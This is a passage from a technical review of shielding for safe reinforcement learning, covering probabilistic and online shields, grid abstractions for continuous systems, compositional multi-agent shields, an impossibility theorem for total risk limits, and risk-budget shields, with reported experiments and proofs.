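Jansen and colleagues trained a simple learning agent for 300 games in each of several mazes, with and without a shield. The agent earned 10 points for each dot and lost 1 per step. It gained 500 for collecting all the dots and lost 500 when a ghost caught it, and either event ended the game. The table shows averages over the training phase.

| Maze size | Ghosts | Time to build the shield | Score without shield | Score with shield | Win rate without shield | Win rate with shield |
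|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 584 s | −359.6 | 535.3 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 1,072 s | −195.6 | 253.9 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 3,681 s | −220.8 | −40.5 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 19,941 s | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

These early results showed that a probabilistic shield for a model of 10¹² states could be built in five and a half hours on a single processor core, but its protection was limited. The agent lost only when a ghost caught it, which still happened in 16 per cent of the shielded games with one ghost, 93 per cent with three and practically all with four. In the largest maze, the shield only delayed capture, which raised the agent's score by giving it time to collect more dots.

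Jansen and colleagues explain that with three or four ghosts, a lookahead of ten steps is too short to keep the agent from being encircled. Treating the ghosts separately may also have contributed, since an encircled agent can escape any one ghost but not all of them together. The experiments do not show which mattered more. The unshielded agent was also a weak baseline, because it chose its actions using only three simple features, such as the distance to the nearest dot.

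In the warehouse, a forklift had to collect packages and bring them to the exit without meeting other forklifts in the narrow corridors. Jansen and colleagues varied the number of crossings that the shield covered, starting with those closest to the exit. Without a shield, the forklift completed its task in 16 per cent of runs, with an average score of −186. Shielding two crossings raised these figures to 31 per cent and −27.6, and shielding eight raised them to 71 per cent and 420. Shielding more than eight had very little further effect, so in this case a partial shield gave most of the benefit.

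### How far ahead is far enough?

In their 2026 experiments, Brorholt and colleagues computed shields from a learned model, with an absolute threshold of θ = 0.05 and lookaheads between 6 and 200 steps. Two of their five tasks show what a short lookahead can miss.

In "crossroads", the agent chooses between two roads and follows the chosen one for 100 steps. One road is safe. The other brings a higher reward, but the agent may slip into an unsafe state. In "gravity", the agent visits a series of checkpoints near a gravity well. The closer it gets, the more likely the well is to drag it in, and the later checkpoints are riskier. The agent can end the run early at one of two exits. The table gives the share of unsafe runs and the average reward of the final policies, averaged over 100 repetitions of the training.

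| Lookahead h | Crossroads: unsafe runs | Crossroads: reward | Gravity: unsafe runs | Gravity: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

In "crossroads", with every shield that looked ahead up to 75 steps, the agent took the dangerous road and had exactly the same risk and reward as an agent without a shield. This suggests that most of the danger lies towards the end of the road. By the time the danger came within range of the lookahead, the agent was already on that road and had no safer alternative. With a lookahead of 100 steps, the shield took the whole road into account and blocked it at the start.

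In "gravity", the change was gradual, and greater safety meant less reward. A longer lookahead both includes more distant dangers and makes the same threshold stricter. With h = 6, the agent may run a 5 per cent risk over the next six steps, while with h = 200 the same 5 per cent has to cover 200 steps. A designer who changes the lookahead therefore also has to reconsider the threshold.

A longer lookahead does not always change the results. In a task where an aircraft had to avoid another plane, each run ended after 20 steps, and lookaheads of 25 and 200 steps gave identical results. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests basing the lookahead on the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time an emergency procedure takes. In the "crossroads" task, the lookahead also has to extend from the last point at which the agent can turn back to the point when the danger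 occurs.

### Computing the shield while the agent is moving

Even with these reductions, a shield computed in advance covers many situations that will never occur. Online shielding computes risks only for states that may come next. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) developed it from the method of Jansen and colleagues in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. It suits agents that don't have to make a decision at every step. A service robot in a corridor, for example, doesn't need to choose a new direction until it reaches the end, so the shield has that time to calculate the risks.

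When the robot sets off, the shield builds a small model that starts from the current positions of the robot and the other agents. Only the other agents make decisions until the robot reaches the end of the corridor, and the model includes every way they might move. From each resulting situation, the model extends h more steps for each direction the robot could take. A model checker computes the minimal risk of each direction, and when the robot arrives, the shield blocks those that are too risky under the δ-shield's rule. The model has no loops because every move brings it closer to the end of the lookahead. A single backward pass is therefore enough to compute the finite-step risks, without having to decide when to stop iterating, as in ordinary value iteration.

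The first result is an average over all the situations the robot might face on arrival. Suppose that another robot will enter the left corridor with probability 0.1, and that a collision there would then be certain. The shield initially gives the left corridor a risk of 0.1, although the risk on arrival will be either 0 or 1. Könighofer and colleagues therefore let the shield update its result whenever another agent makes a decision, if there is enough time. The update takes little computation because the model's probabilities stay the same and only the starting point changes, so the shield can reuse the values it has already computed.

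They tested the method on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each snake has to avoid the other and its own body. For each lookahead, they measured 200 shield computations:

- Up to 17 steps, even the slowest computation took less than a second.
- With 20 steps, the average was still below one second, but the slowest took about three seconds.
- Close to 30 steps, the average exceeded ten seconds, and the slowest computations took minutes.

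Computation time grew exponentially with the lookahead but hardly changed when the snakes grew from 10 to 15 segments, although longer snakes have exponentially more possible positions. A lookahead of 15 steps was enough to prevent every loss by collision while a simple agent learned the game. Könighofer and colleagues compare their times with the six hours that Jansen and colleagues needed for a large PAC-MAN maze with a lookahead of ten steps. The two games differ, so this comparison gives only a rough idea of the time saved. It also compares a one-off computation with one that recurs at every decision.

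Online shielding has no upper bound on its computation time, so the agent must be able to wait safely if the shield has not finished, which a robot can usually do by stopping but an aircraft cannot. If the agent has to decide at every step, there is almost no time for the computation and the small models become large. Additional agents also multiply the size of these models, as they do in a shield computed in advance. Könighofer and colleagues recommend the method when the time between decisions is longer than the average computation, with a lookahead that reaches beyond the following decision.

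### Continuous systems

Positions and speeds can take infinitely many values, so no table can list all the states of a moving machine. The usual remedy is to divide the state space into a grid of cells and treat each cell as a single state. A cell C has a transition to a cell C′ under action a if at least one state in C can lead to a state in C′. The backward search for the classical shield then runs on the cells, starting from every cell that contains an unsafe state. At runtime, the shield looks up the cell that contains the current state.

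As with any abstraction, the shield is correct for the original system if the list of transitions is complete. It may be more cautious than necessary, because a single dangerous state in a cell can make an action unavailable throughout the cell. Smaller cells reduce this problem, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 intervals per variable, two variables give 10,000 cells and six give 10¹².

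Finding all the transitions is hard because many machines are hybrid systems, in which smooth motion alternates with sudden changes, such as a ball that falls and then bounces. For hybrid systems in general, no algorithm can decide which states are reachable. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) therefore estimates the transitions by simulation, and Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues automated this method in *Uppaal Coshy* (2025). Their tool places a regular grid of sample points in each cell, simulates every action from every point, and records which cells the simulations reach. With four values for each of two variables, this gives 16 starting points per cell. If the outcomes involve chance, the user can have the tool repeat each simulation several times.

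This procedure can miss a transition that no simulation produces, and the shield may then allow an action that leads to an accident. The correctness theorem no longer applies in that case. More simulations make such gaps less likely, and users can test the finished shield statistically, but neither step proves that the shield is correct.

The shield also depends on how the user treats states outside the grid and which variables the grid includes. In the main example of Brorholt and colleagues, a player has to keep a ball bouncing, and a fast ball can leave the range of positions and speeds that the grid covers. Declaring everything outside the grid safe makes the shield more permissive, while declaring it unsafe makes the shield stop the player from hitting a ball that is already fast. Omitting a variable removes a dimension from the grid, and the tool then fixes that variable at its value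 in the initial state. This is harmless for a variable that only counts costs, but it can make the shield incorrect if the variable affects the motion.

A better choice of coordinates can help far more than a finer grid. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a point that circles a round obstacle. The point stays at the same distance from the centre, so if it starts outside the obstacle, it never enters it. But on a grid of squares with side length 1, the backward search marks every cell as unsafe. A square is marked unsafe if any state in it moves into an unsafe square, so the marking spreads from the squares that overlap the obstacle to the whole grid.

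In polar coordinates, the position consists of an angle and a distance r from the centre. The obstacle's edge is now a straight line of constant r, and the point moves parallel to it. No cell outside the obstacle leads to one inside, so a coarse grid suffices and the backward search adds no cells after its first step. To find the transitions of a cell in the new coordinates, the method converts its states to the original coordinates, applies the known laws of motion there, and converts the results back. Brorholt and colleagues prove that the resulting shield is correct for the original system. If several original states share the same new coordinates, the method has to consider all of them, which can make the shield more cautious.

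In three case studies, this approach outperformed an ordinary grid by several orders of magnitude, and the final controllers also performed slightly better. Suitable coordinates are hard to find. Brorholt and colleagues used their knowledge of the system in two of the cases and a heuristic in the third. Quantities that stay constant during the motion, like the distance in this example, are good candidates.

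### Several agents, one shield each

The number of states also explodes when one shield has to protect many cooperating agents. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) give each agent its own small shield, based only on what that agent can observe. Their main example is a line of cars in which the environment drives the front car and a separate agent drives each of the others. Once per second, each agent chooses to brake, keep its speed or accelerate. It observes its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the distance to it, which must always stay between 0 and 200 metres.

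A first attempt requires each car to keep its distance from the car in front. No shield can meet this requirement for any car except the last in line, because a car cannot stop the one behind from running into it. After such a crash both cars are out of control, so the car that was hit can no longer guarantee its distance from the car in front.

Assume-guarantee reasoning solves this problem. The rear car's shield guarantees that the car will never hit the one in front, without assuming anything about other agents. The second car's shield assumes this guarantee and provides the same one with respect to the third car, and so on up the line. Brorholt and colleagues prove that the individual shields together keep the whole line safe. The cars do not need to communicate while driving, because the designer fixes each car's responsibilities in advance.

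Individual shields take much less time to compute than a joint shield. For three cars, Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a joint shield after 12 hours, when the computation was less than 3 per cent complete. When they reduced the maximum distance from 200 to 50 metres, the joint shield took 78 minutes, compared with 3 seconds for the individual shields. For the full range of distances, one individual shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine controlled cars in a line of ten could use a copy of it. For a chemical plant with ten connected tanks, the individual shields took less than a second in total.

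The method works only under certain conditions:

- The individual guarantees must together imply the overall safety requirement.
- Each agent must be able to tell from its own observations whether it is keeping its guarantee.
- The agents need an order in which each relies only on the guarantees of those before it. Otherwise two agents could each justify their behaviour by the promise of the other, and the proof would be circular.
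- Each agent must have a shield that can keep its guarantee under these assumptions.

So far, people have to find suitable guarantees themselves, which Brorholt and colleagues call an art. The guarantees can be stricter than the original requirement. In the chemical plant, only the two tanks that supply the consumers must never run empty. But these two depend on the other tanks for their supply, so the designers required every tank to keep some liquid.

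Separate shields can also block useful joint actions that are safe. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a minimal example. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the combination (1,1) is unsafe. Neither agent can safely choose 1 without knowing what the other will do, so separate shields permit only (0,0). If (1,0) earns the team the most, the shields block its best option. The agents can recover that option through a contract in which the second agent commits to always choosing 0, because the first can then safely choose 1.

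Adalat and colleagues allow contracts in which the agents rely on each other's promises in both directions. To avoid circular reasoning, they check all the promises together, with a backward search over the combined states of the environment and the promises. The agents can then act independently at runtime. In the larger of their six test environments, the search considered up to 12,001 possible contracts and found up to 390 that were safe. Where ordinary separate shields were usable, contracts brought a higher reward than those shields did, close to that of a shielded central controller. However, unlike the ordered method of Brorholt and colleagues, the check has to cover the combined state space, so the model must already be small enough to analyse as a whole.

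Both methods provide only absolute guarantees, which are easy to combine because agents that each cause no accidents cause none together. Small risks, however, add up. If each of nine cars had a crash probability of up to 0.01, the probability of at least one crash could be as high as 0.09. Adalat and colleagues leave probabilistic contracts to future work.

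## Can a shield enforce a total risk limit and still allow every safe policy?

Individually acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable total. In the shortcut example, a threshold shield either allows both shortcuts or blocks both, even though an agent that takes only one stays within the limit of 0.2. A shield with memory can allow the first shortcut and then block the second. However, Heck and colleagues proved that even a shield with a complete record of the run cannot always enforce a total risk limit while leaving every safe policy unchanged.

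### What information a shield has

Heck and colleagues define a shield as a function that takes the history of the run and the agent's proposed next choice, and returns the choice that takes effect. A choice is a probability distribution over the available actions, such as "the shortcut or the detour, each with probability 0.5". The history lists the states and actions so far and the distributions from which the actions were drawn. The distributions matter because an agent that always takes the shortcut has a higher total risk than one that tosses a coin to decide, even if both have just taken the shortcut.

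When one of their shields rejects a choice, the shield substitutes a choice among the safest actions, those with Q_min(s,a) = V_min(s). The history then records the replacement, not the original proposal.

This definition covers the classical shield, the δ-shields and shields with any amount of memory. The shield has no advance access to the agent's policy. It can react to what the agent does in the current run, but it has no information about what the agent would have done if the random outcomes had been different.

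A shield allows a policy if it never changes any of the policy's choices. Heck and colleagues state two guarantees that one would like a shield to have:

- **Strong safety:** whatever policy the agent follows, the shielded policy reaches an unsafe state with probability at most p.
- **Strong permissiveness:** the shield allows every safe policy.

These two properties extend the correctness and minimum interference of classical shielding to risk limits above zero. When the limit p is 0, the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues has both.

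### The impossibility theorem

The counterexample has five states: a start state s0, two intermediate states s1 and s2, a goal and a crash. In s0 the agent has only one action, which leads to s1 or s2 with probability 0.5 each. In both s1 and s2 it can choose a safe action, which always leads to the goal, or a risky one, which always leads to the crash. The total risk limit is 0.5.

| Choice in s1 | Choice in s2 | Probability of a crash | Within the limit of 0.5? |
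|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 0 | yes |
| risky | safe | 0.5 | yes |
| safe | risky | 0.5 | yes |
| risky | risky | 1 | no |

Suppose some shield has both guarantees. The policy that takes the risk only in s1 and the policy that takes it only in s2 are both safe, so the shield has to allow the risky action in each state under the corresponding policy. Suppose the agent instead takes the risk in both states. When a run reaches s1, the history and the proposed choice are the same as for the agent that takes the risk only in s1, so the shield's output is the same too. The same argument applies to s2. The shield therefore changes nothing and the agent crashes with probability 1, which contradicts strong safety.

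The argument works for every limit p strictly between 0 and 1. Let x be the smaller of p/2 and (1 − p)/2. The process now moves from s0 to s1 and s2 with probability x each, directly to the crash with probability p − x, and otherwise to the goal. One risky action brings the total risk to exactly p, and two bring it to p + x.

The limit applies to all the runs a policy can produce, but a shield observes only one of them. This makes no difference at p = 0, because a single choice that carries any risk in a reachable situation makes the whole policy unsafe. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) describes the classical case using a maximally permissive winning strategy, a single rule that permits as much as possible while guaranteeing safety. Where such a rule exists, it directly provides a shield that interferes as little as possible. The five-state example has no such rule, because the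 two policies that take one risk are each safe, but no safe rule permits both.

Researchers encountered this conflict before they applied shields to reinforcement learning. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (2015) gives an example with a risk limit of 0.3 in which allowing a set of safe policies also allows another policy with a risk of 0.36. The theorem of Heck and colleagues shows that remembering the run does not resolve the conflict. More information from the agent can resolve it. In the shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the agent declares in advance how much risk it may take in each possible next state.

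### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Since a shield cannot observe the other branches, it has to assume something about how the agent would have acted there. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues assumes the agent would have acted as safely as possible, and the pessimistic shield assumes it would have acted as dangerously as possible.

The optimistic shield keeps a running total of incurred risk, which measures how much riskier the agent's choices have been than the safest ones. Let μ_k be the choice at step k and let Q_min(s_k,μ_k) be the average action risk under that choice. Let w_k be the probability, calculated from the start, that a run follows exactly the observed path as far as s_k. Then

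incurred risk = Σ_k w_k · (Q_min(s_k,μ_k) − V_min(s_k)).

The sum includes the choice the agent is proposing. The shield permits this choice if the sum is at most p − V_min(s0), the avoidable risk that the limit allows.

Incurred safety measures the opposite, namely how much safer the choices have been than the most dangerous ones. Let V_max(s) be the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state from s that any policy can produce, and let Q_max(s,μ) be the risk of making choice μ and then acting as dangerously as possible. Then

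incurred safety = Σ_k w_k · (V_max(s_k) − Q_max(s_k,μ_k)).

The pessimistic shield permits a choice only if this sum is at least V_max(s0) − p.

In the shortcut example, V_max is 0.271 in s0, 0.19 in s1 and 0.1 in s2. With p = 0.2, the optimistic shield allows an incurred risk of up to 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, and the pessimistic shield requires an incurred safety of at least 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071. Suppose the agent proposes to take the first shortcut with probability 0.5:

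- The incurred risk is (0.5 · 0.19 + 0.5 · 0.1) − 0.1 = 0.045. This is below 0.1, so the optimistic shield permits the choice.
- The incurred safety is 0.271 − (0.5 · 0.271 + 0.5 · 0.19) = 0.0405. This is below 0.071, so the pessimistic shield blocks the choice and the agent takes the detour.

Extending the example by one step shows how the optimistic shield can fail. Suppose the agent always proposes the second shortcut. If it took the first shortcut and survived, which has probability 0.45, the second adds 0.45 · 0.09 = 0.0405 to its incurred risk, for a total of 0.0855. If it took the detour first, the second shortcut adds 0.5 · 0.09 = 0.045, for a total of 0.09. Both totals are below 0.1, so the shield never intervenes. The agent still crashes with probability 0.5 · 0.271 + 0.5 · 0.19 = 0.2305, because it uses up most of the same allowance in each branch.

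The optimistic shield does prevent risk from accumulating along a single path. An agent that always takes the first shortcut incurs a risk of 0.09. Taking the second as well would add 0.9 · 0.09 = 0.081 and raise the total to 0.171, so the shield replaces it with the detour. The agent can take one shortcut but not two, and no threshold shield enforces this limit.

The pessimistic shield keeps the total risk within the limit of 0.2, whatever the agent proposes. After a detour in s0, the agent has an incurred safety of 0.081 and may take the shortcut in s1. But if it tries to start with the shortcut, its incurred safety is zero and the shield intervenes, even if the agent would have taken the detour next and stayed within the limit. The cautious rule that Jansen and colleagues rejected also blocks the first shortcut at this limit. Unlike that rule, the pessimistic shield always leaves the agent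 at least one action, because it never blocks the safest ones.

### Strong and weak guarantees

Heck and colleagues proved that the optimistic shield has strong permissiveness and the pessimistic shield has strong safety. The proof for the optimistic shield considers how far a policy's risk exceeds the unavoidable minimum V_min(s0). The terms in the formula for incurred risk, summed over every possible history, never exceed this excess. For a safe policy, the excess is at most the allowance, p − V_min(s0). A single run contains only some of the terms, so its incurred risk also stays within the allowance, and the shield never intervenes.

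The proof for the pessimistic shield is similar. The incurred safety in any run is at most the difference between V_max(s0) and the policy's actual risk. Once the incurred safety in a run reaches V_max(s0) − p, the policy must therefore be safe, whatever it does in the other branches. If no run reaches this value, the shield replaces every choice with the safest actions, so the resulting policy has the minimal risk.

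Each shield also has a weaker version of the guarantee it lacks. The optimistic shield is weakly safe, which means the choices executed in the current run are always compatible with at least one safe policy. The pessimistic shield is weakly permissive, which means it changes a choice only if the agent's choices so far, including the proposed one, are compatible with an unsafe policy. When p = 0, both shields are the same as the classical shield.

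For every δ and every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are models in which the multiplicative δ-shield lacks even the weak guarantees. For example, suppose δ is 0.5, the total risk limit is 0.2, and the first state has one action with the minimal risk of 0.2 and another with a risk of 0.3. The shield allows the riskier action because 0.5 · 0.3 is less than 0.2. If the agent chooses it, its policy exceeds the limit whatever it does later. The shield also lacks weak permissiveness, because it blocks every risky action in states where the minimal risk is zero, even if no policy in the model can exceed the limit.

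### Saturated shields

In the five-state example, the pessimistic shield permits only the safe actions. This is stricter than necessary, since a shield could allow the risky action in one of the two states and still keep the total risk at 0.5. Heck and colleagues call a shield saturated if it has strong safety and no safe shield allows all the same policies and at least one more.

The example has infinitely many saturated shields. For any number x between 0 and 1, one of them allows the risky action with probability up to x in s1 and up to 1 − x in s2. The highest possible total risk is 0.5 · x + 0.5 · (1 − x) = 0.5. With x = 1, the agent has complete freedom in s1 and none in s2, and with x = 0.5, it may take the risky action up to half the time in either state. None of these shields allows all the policies that another allows and more. The safety requirement does not determine which shield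 is best, so the choice has to depend on what the agent needs to do.

Heck and colleagues proved that a saturated shield exists for every MDP and every limit that at least one policy can meet. Their general proof uses the axiom of choice, so it does not show how to compute one. They also proved that the choices a saturated shield allows at each point form a convex set, so if it allows two choices, it also allows every random mixture of them.

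Every saturated shield allows everything that the pessimistic shield allows and nothing that the optimistic shield blocks. If the optimistic shield allows a choice, at least one saturated shield allows it too. Heck and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the pessimistic shield allows exactly the choices that every saturated shield allows.

### Building a shield from observed choices

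A practical way to choose among the saturated shields is to use the choices that the agent actually makes. Heck and colleagues begin with a shield that permits only the safest actions and go through a log of the agent's histories and choices. For each entry, they try allowing the choice at that point, together with the earlier choices that lead there. They compute the highest total risk that any policy could reach under the enlarged shield, and if it exceeds p, they return to the previous shield.

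The calculation works backwards through the tree of stored histories. At each point it takes the riskiest choice that the shield would allow, and outside the tree it uses the minimal risk, because only the safest actions are available there. In the shortcut example with p = 0.2, the construction could proceed as follows:

| Choice to be added | Highest total risk afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
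| shortcut in s0 | 0.19 | added |
| shortcut in s1, after a shortcut in s0 | 0.271 | discarded |
| shortcut in s1, after a detour in s0 | 0.19 | added |

The finished shield lets the agent take either shortcut but not both, and its total risk provably stays within the limit. After any finite log, some saturated shield gives the same answer as the constructed shield for every entry. As the log grows, the constructed shield approaches a saturated one but may never reach it.

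The result depends on the order of the log entries. In the five-state example, if the risky action in s1 comes first, the shield accepts it and later rejects the risky action in s2. If the order is switched, the shield accepts the action in s2 and rejects the one in s1. A choice that contributes little to the agent's task can therefore use up risk that a more useful choice would need later. Heck and colleagues suggest filtering the log with another shield first to prevent this.

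The safety check requires a complete and correct model. Heck and colleagues expect that a safety-relevant model would be enough, but they leave it to future work to establish which guarantees would still hold.

### Updating the shield between episodes

The construction can also work online, without a log collected in advance. The shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. During each episode, which is one run of the agent, the online version records the choices that the agent proposes, including those the shield blocks. At the end of the episode, it tries to add them to the shield in the same way as entries from a log. The shield therefore blocks each new choice the first time the agent proposes it, but may allow it from the next episode on.

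This is safe because the shield stays fixed during each episode and its total risk across all branches is at most p, whatever happened in earlier episodes. The guarantee applies to each episode separately, so with p = 0.05, a hundred episodes could still lead to five accidents on average.

Updating the shield after every step would let the agent use a newly accepted choice immediately, but the procedure as a whole would be unsafe even though each shield in the sequence is safe on its own. Suppose that in the five-state example the agent always proposes the risky action, and the shield initially permits only safe ones. Whether chance leads to s1 or s2, the shield can add the risky action there because it has not yet allowed one in the other state, so the agent crashes in both cases.

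The update happens after the random transition to s1 or s2, so the entire allowance is available in either branch. If updates happen only between episodes, the shield must divide the allowance between the branches before the next run reaches one of them.

### Shields without memory

The constructed shields store complete histories, so they distinguish two runs that differ only in a single early step. A memoryless shield decides using only the current state and the proposed choice. It needs less storage, and once it has accepted a choice in a state, the agent can make that choice there in every run.

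Enforcing a total risk limit reduces flexibility. In the shortcut example, a memoryless shield that keeps the total risk within 0.2 can allow the shortcut in s0 or in s1, but it cannot let the agent choose between them during the run. It can still be more useful than an absolute threshold, which allows both shortcuts or neither.

A memoryless shield can thus enforce a total risk limit, as long as its construction includes a check of the total. Brorholt and colleagues use a threshold for their memoryless shield and do not check the total.

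Memoryless shields are closely related to the multi-strategies in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015). A multi-strategy gives the controller a set of permitted actions in each state. The goal is to permit as many actions as possible while ensuring that every way of choosing among them satisfies the requirement. The set can itself be random. Suppose it contains both east and south with probability 0.5, only south with probability 0.3 and only east with probability 0.2. The controller can then go east with any probability from 0.2 to 0.7, depending on what it does when it has both options. Finding the most permissive multi-strategy according to an overall score is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in all cases. Heck and colleagues avoid this optimisation by adding choices one at a time from observed behaviour, but the result depends on the order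 in which they add them.

### What the experiments found

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four models: a small corridor with a pit (15 states), a device that has to serve requests before its battery runs out (797 states), and two drone-delivery tasks (1,859 and about 87,000 states). In each model, they used a greedy agent trained only for reward, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices, and an agent that picked actions at random. They set risk limits of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 in the corridor and 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2 elsewhere, which gives 36 combinations of model, agent and limit. For each combination, they measured the remaining probability of an accident and the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed during the first 50 steps. They did not measure reward, and a shield that allows many choices may still block the ones that matter most for the task.

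For the greedy agent in the smaller drone task, with a limit of 0.2, the results were:

| Shield | Probability of an accident | Choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.240 | all |
| classical | 0.000 | 20.7% |
| pessimistic | 0.000 | 20.7% |
| optimistic | 0.242 | almost 100% |
| additive δ-shield | 0.240 | almost 100% |
| constructed from a log | 0.200 | 65.6% |
| constructed online | 0.160 | 53.8% |
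| constructed, memoryless | 0.054 | 23.9% |

The figures for the optimistic and online shields come from simulation, so they contain some random error. The shield built from the log used the whole limit and allowed three times as many choices as the classical shield. The online shield came fairly close to these results without any data in advance. The additive δ-shield had no effect on the agent, whose risk stayed above the limit.

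The pessimistic shield was hardly more permissive than the classical one in any of the experiments. The optimistic shield often exceeded the risk limit by a wide margin. The probability of an accident was 0.785 with the random agent in the larger drone task, against a limit of 0.01. Random behaviour is so hard for this shield to control because the formula for incurred risk weights each step by the probability of the exact path so far, which shrinks rapidly when the agent chooses at random. After a few steps, even a very dangerous choice adds almost nothing to the calculated risk.

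In most cases, the constructed shields were the most permissive of those that stayed within the limit. The exceptions were mainly at a limit of 0.2. In the larger drone task, the additive δ-shield reduced the greedy agent's risk from 0.912 to 0.139 while allowing 91.5 per cent of its choices. The shield from the log allowed 74.3 per cent, at a risk of 0.200. But the δ-shield is not guaranteed to do as well elsewhere. In the battery task, it left the greedy agent's risk at 0.479 under all three limits.

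Memory also did not always help. In the battery task with a random agent and a limit of 0.2, the memoryless shield allowed practically every choice, while the shield with full histories allowed only 84.1 per cent. The agent's risk without a shield was 0.131, already below the limit, so neither shield needed to block anything. The memoryless shield has an advantage with a random agent because such an agent seldom repeats a long history exactly, and a memoryless shield can apply what it has accepted in one run to all the others.

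Heck and colleagues built the logged shields from one million steps of each agent's behaviour, but in most cases 40,000 steps were enough to come close to the final share of allowed choices. The greedy agent in the smaller drone task needed more. At runtime, the logged shields handled 1,600 to 2,300 queries per second and the online shields 700 to 1,800, including simulation, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the classical shield. The logged and online shields are slower because they may have to solve a small linear program to check whether a proposed choice is a mixture of allowed ones. Longer episodes slow the online shields further. In the smaller drone task, their speed fell from 2,200 queries per second with 10-step episodes to 300 with 200-step episodes.

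Memory use stayed below 500 megabytes and depended more on the variety of stored histories than on the size of the model. The logged shield took 229 megabytes for the smaller drone task and 126 for the larger one, whose model has almost fifty times as many states. In the battery task, the memoryless version reduced memory use from 391 to 27 megabytes.

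## How does a risk budget let a shield be safe without being overcautious?

The shields of Heck and colleagues rely on an assumption about what the agent would have done in branches that the run did not reach, because they have no information about it. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, replaces this assumption by making the agent commit in advance to a risk budget for each branch. The agent starts each run with a budget equal to the total risk limit p. At every step, it assigns a budget to each possible next state before chance decides which one occurs.

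### The rules for assigning budgets

The budget becomes part of the state. An extended state (s,b) consists of a state s of the MDP and a budget b, the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state that the agent may still incur from there. A run starts in (s0,p). In (s,b), the agent chooses an action a and a budget b′(s′) for every possible next state s′, subject to two rules:

Σ_s′ P(s,a,s′) · b′(s′) ≤ b,

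b′(s′) ≥ V_min(s′) for every s′.

Under the first rule, the next budget may not exceed the current budget b on average, so one next state can receive more than b if others receive less. The second rule excludes budgets that no policy could meet. It also gives every unsafe state a budget of 1, because V_min is 1 there. The first rule therefore counts the full probability of an immediate accident. If the next state is s′, the run continues from (s′,b′(s′)).

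In the shortcut example with p = 0.2, suppose the agent takes the shortcut in s0. It has to reserve a budget of 1 for the crash, and for s1 it can reserve at most b′, where

0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · b′ ≤ 0.2, so b′ ≤ 0.111.

In s1, the second shortcut needs a budget of at least 0.19, so the agent cannot simply take it. It can still toss a weighted coin, because the first rule applies to the average over a random choice. If it takes the shortcut with probability x and the detour otherwise, it needs

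0.19 · x + 0.1 · (1 − x) ≤ 0.111, so x ≤ 0.123.

If the agent takes the detour in s0 instead, the full 0.2 remains for s1. The second shortcut needs only 0.19, so the agent may take it outright.

The agent can also randomise its first choice. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues let it assign a different budget to the same next state depending on which action it takes. For example, a policy might take both shortcuts or both detours, with equal probability. The agent reserves 0.19 for s1 after a shortcut and 0.1 after a detour. The average is 0.5 · (0.1 + 0.9 · 0.19) + 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.1855, so the shield accepts the policy. Always taking the second shortcut after a randomised first choice would require reserving 0.19 after a detour as well. This would raise the average to 0.2305, so the shield would reject that policy, which the optimistic shield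 allowed.

### Why the budget limits the risk

The safety theorem states that an agent in (s,b) reaches an unsafe state with probability at most b, whatever policy it follows within the rules. The proof is by induction on the number of steps:

- Within zero steps, the probability is 1 if s is unsafe and 0 otherwise. In an unsafe state the budget is 1, so the claim holds in both cases.
- Suppose the claim holds for n steps. The probability of reaching an unsafe state within n + 1 steps is the average, over the possible next states, of the probability of reaching one within n steps from there. By assumption, each of these probabilities is at most the budget of the state in question. Their average is therefore at most the average next budget, which is at most b by the first rule.

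As n grows, the probability approaches that of ever reaching an unsafe state, which is therefore also at most b. At the start of the run, b equals p. The argument does not depend on what the agent has learned, so the bound holds from the first training episode. The 2025 proof covers policies that depend only on the current state and budget, and the theorem in *Robust Shielding* extends it to policies with any memory.

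The agent also needs at least one permitted option in every extended state. If the risks are known exactly, it can always take the safest action and give each next state a budget equal to that state's minimal risk. This is permitted because those budgets average to V_min(s), which is at most b.

In practice, the shield uses an upper bound V⁺ in place of V_min, but some upper bounds can leave the agent with no permitted action. Suppose that V⁺ is 0.12 in s0 and 0.15 in s1, while the true minimal risk is 0.1 in both. An agent in s0 with a budget of 0.12 then cannot act, because even the detour requires a budget of 0.15. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore require that a further round of value iteration does not raise V⁺ in any state, which guarantees that the agent always has at least one permitted action. Optimistic value iteration checks the same condition.

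### Why the impossibility theorem does not apply

In the five-state example behind the impossibility theorem, the agent's only action in s0 leads to s1 or s2 with equal probability. The risky action always causes a crash, so the limit of 0.5 allows it in only one of those two states. In s0, the agent must now also choose budgets b₁ for s1 and b₂ for s2. The first rule requires 0.5 · b₁ + 0.5 · b₂ ≤ 0.5, so b₁ + b₂ can be at most 1.

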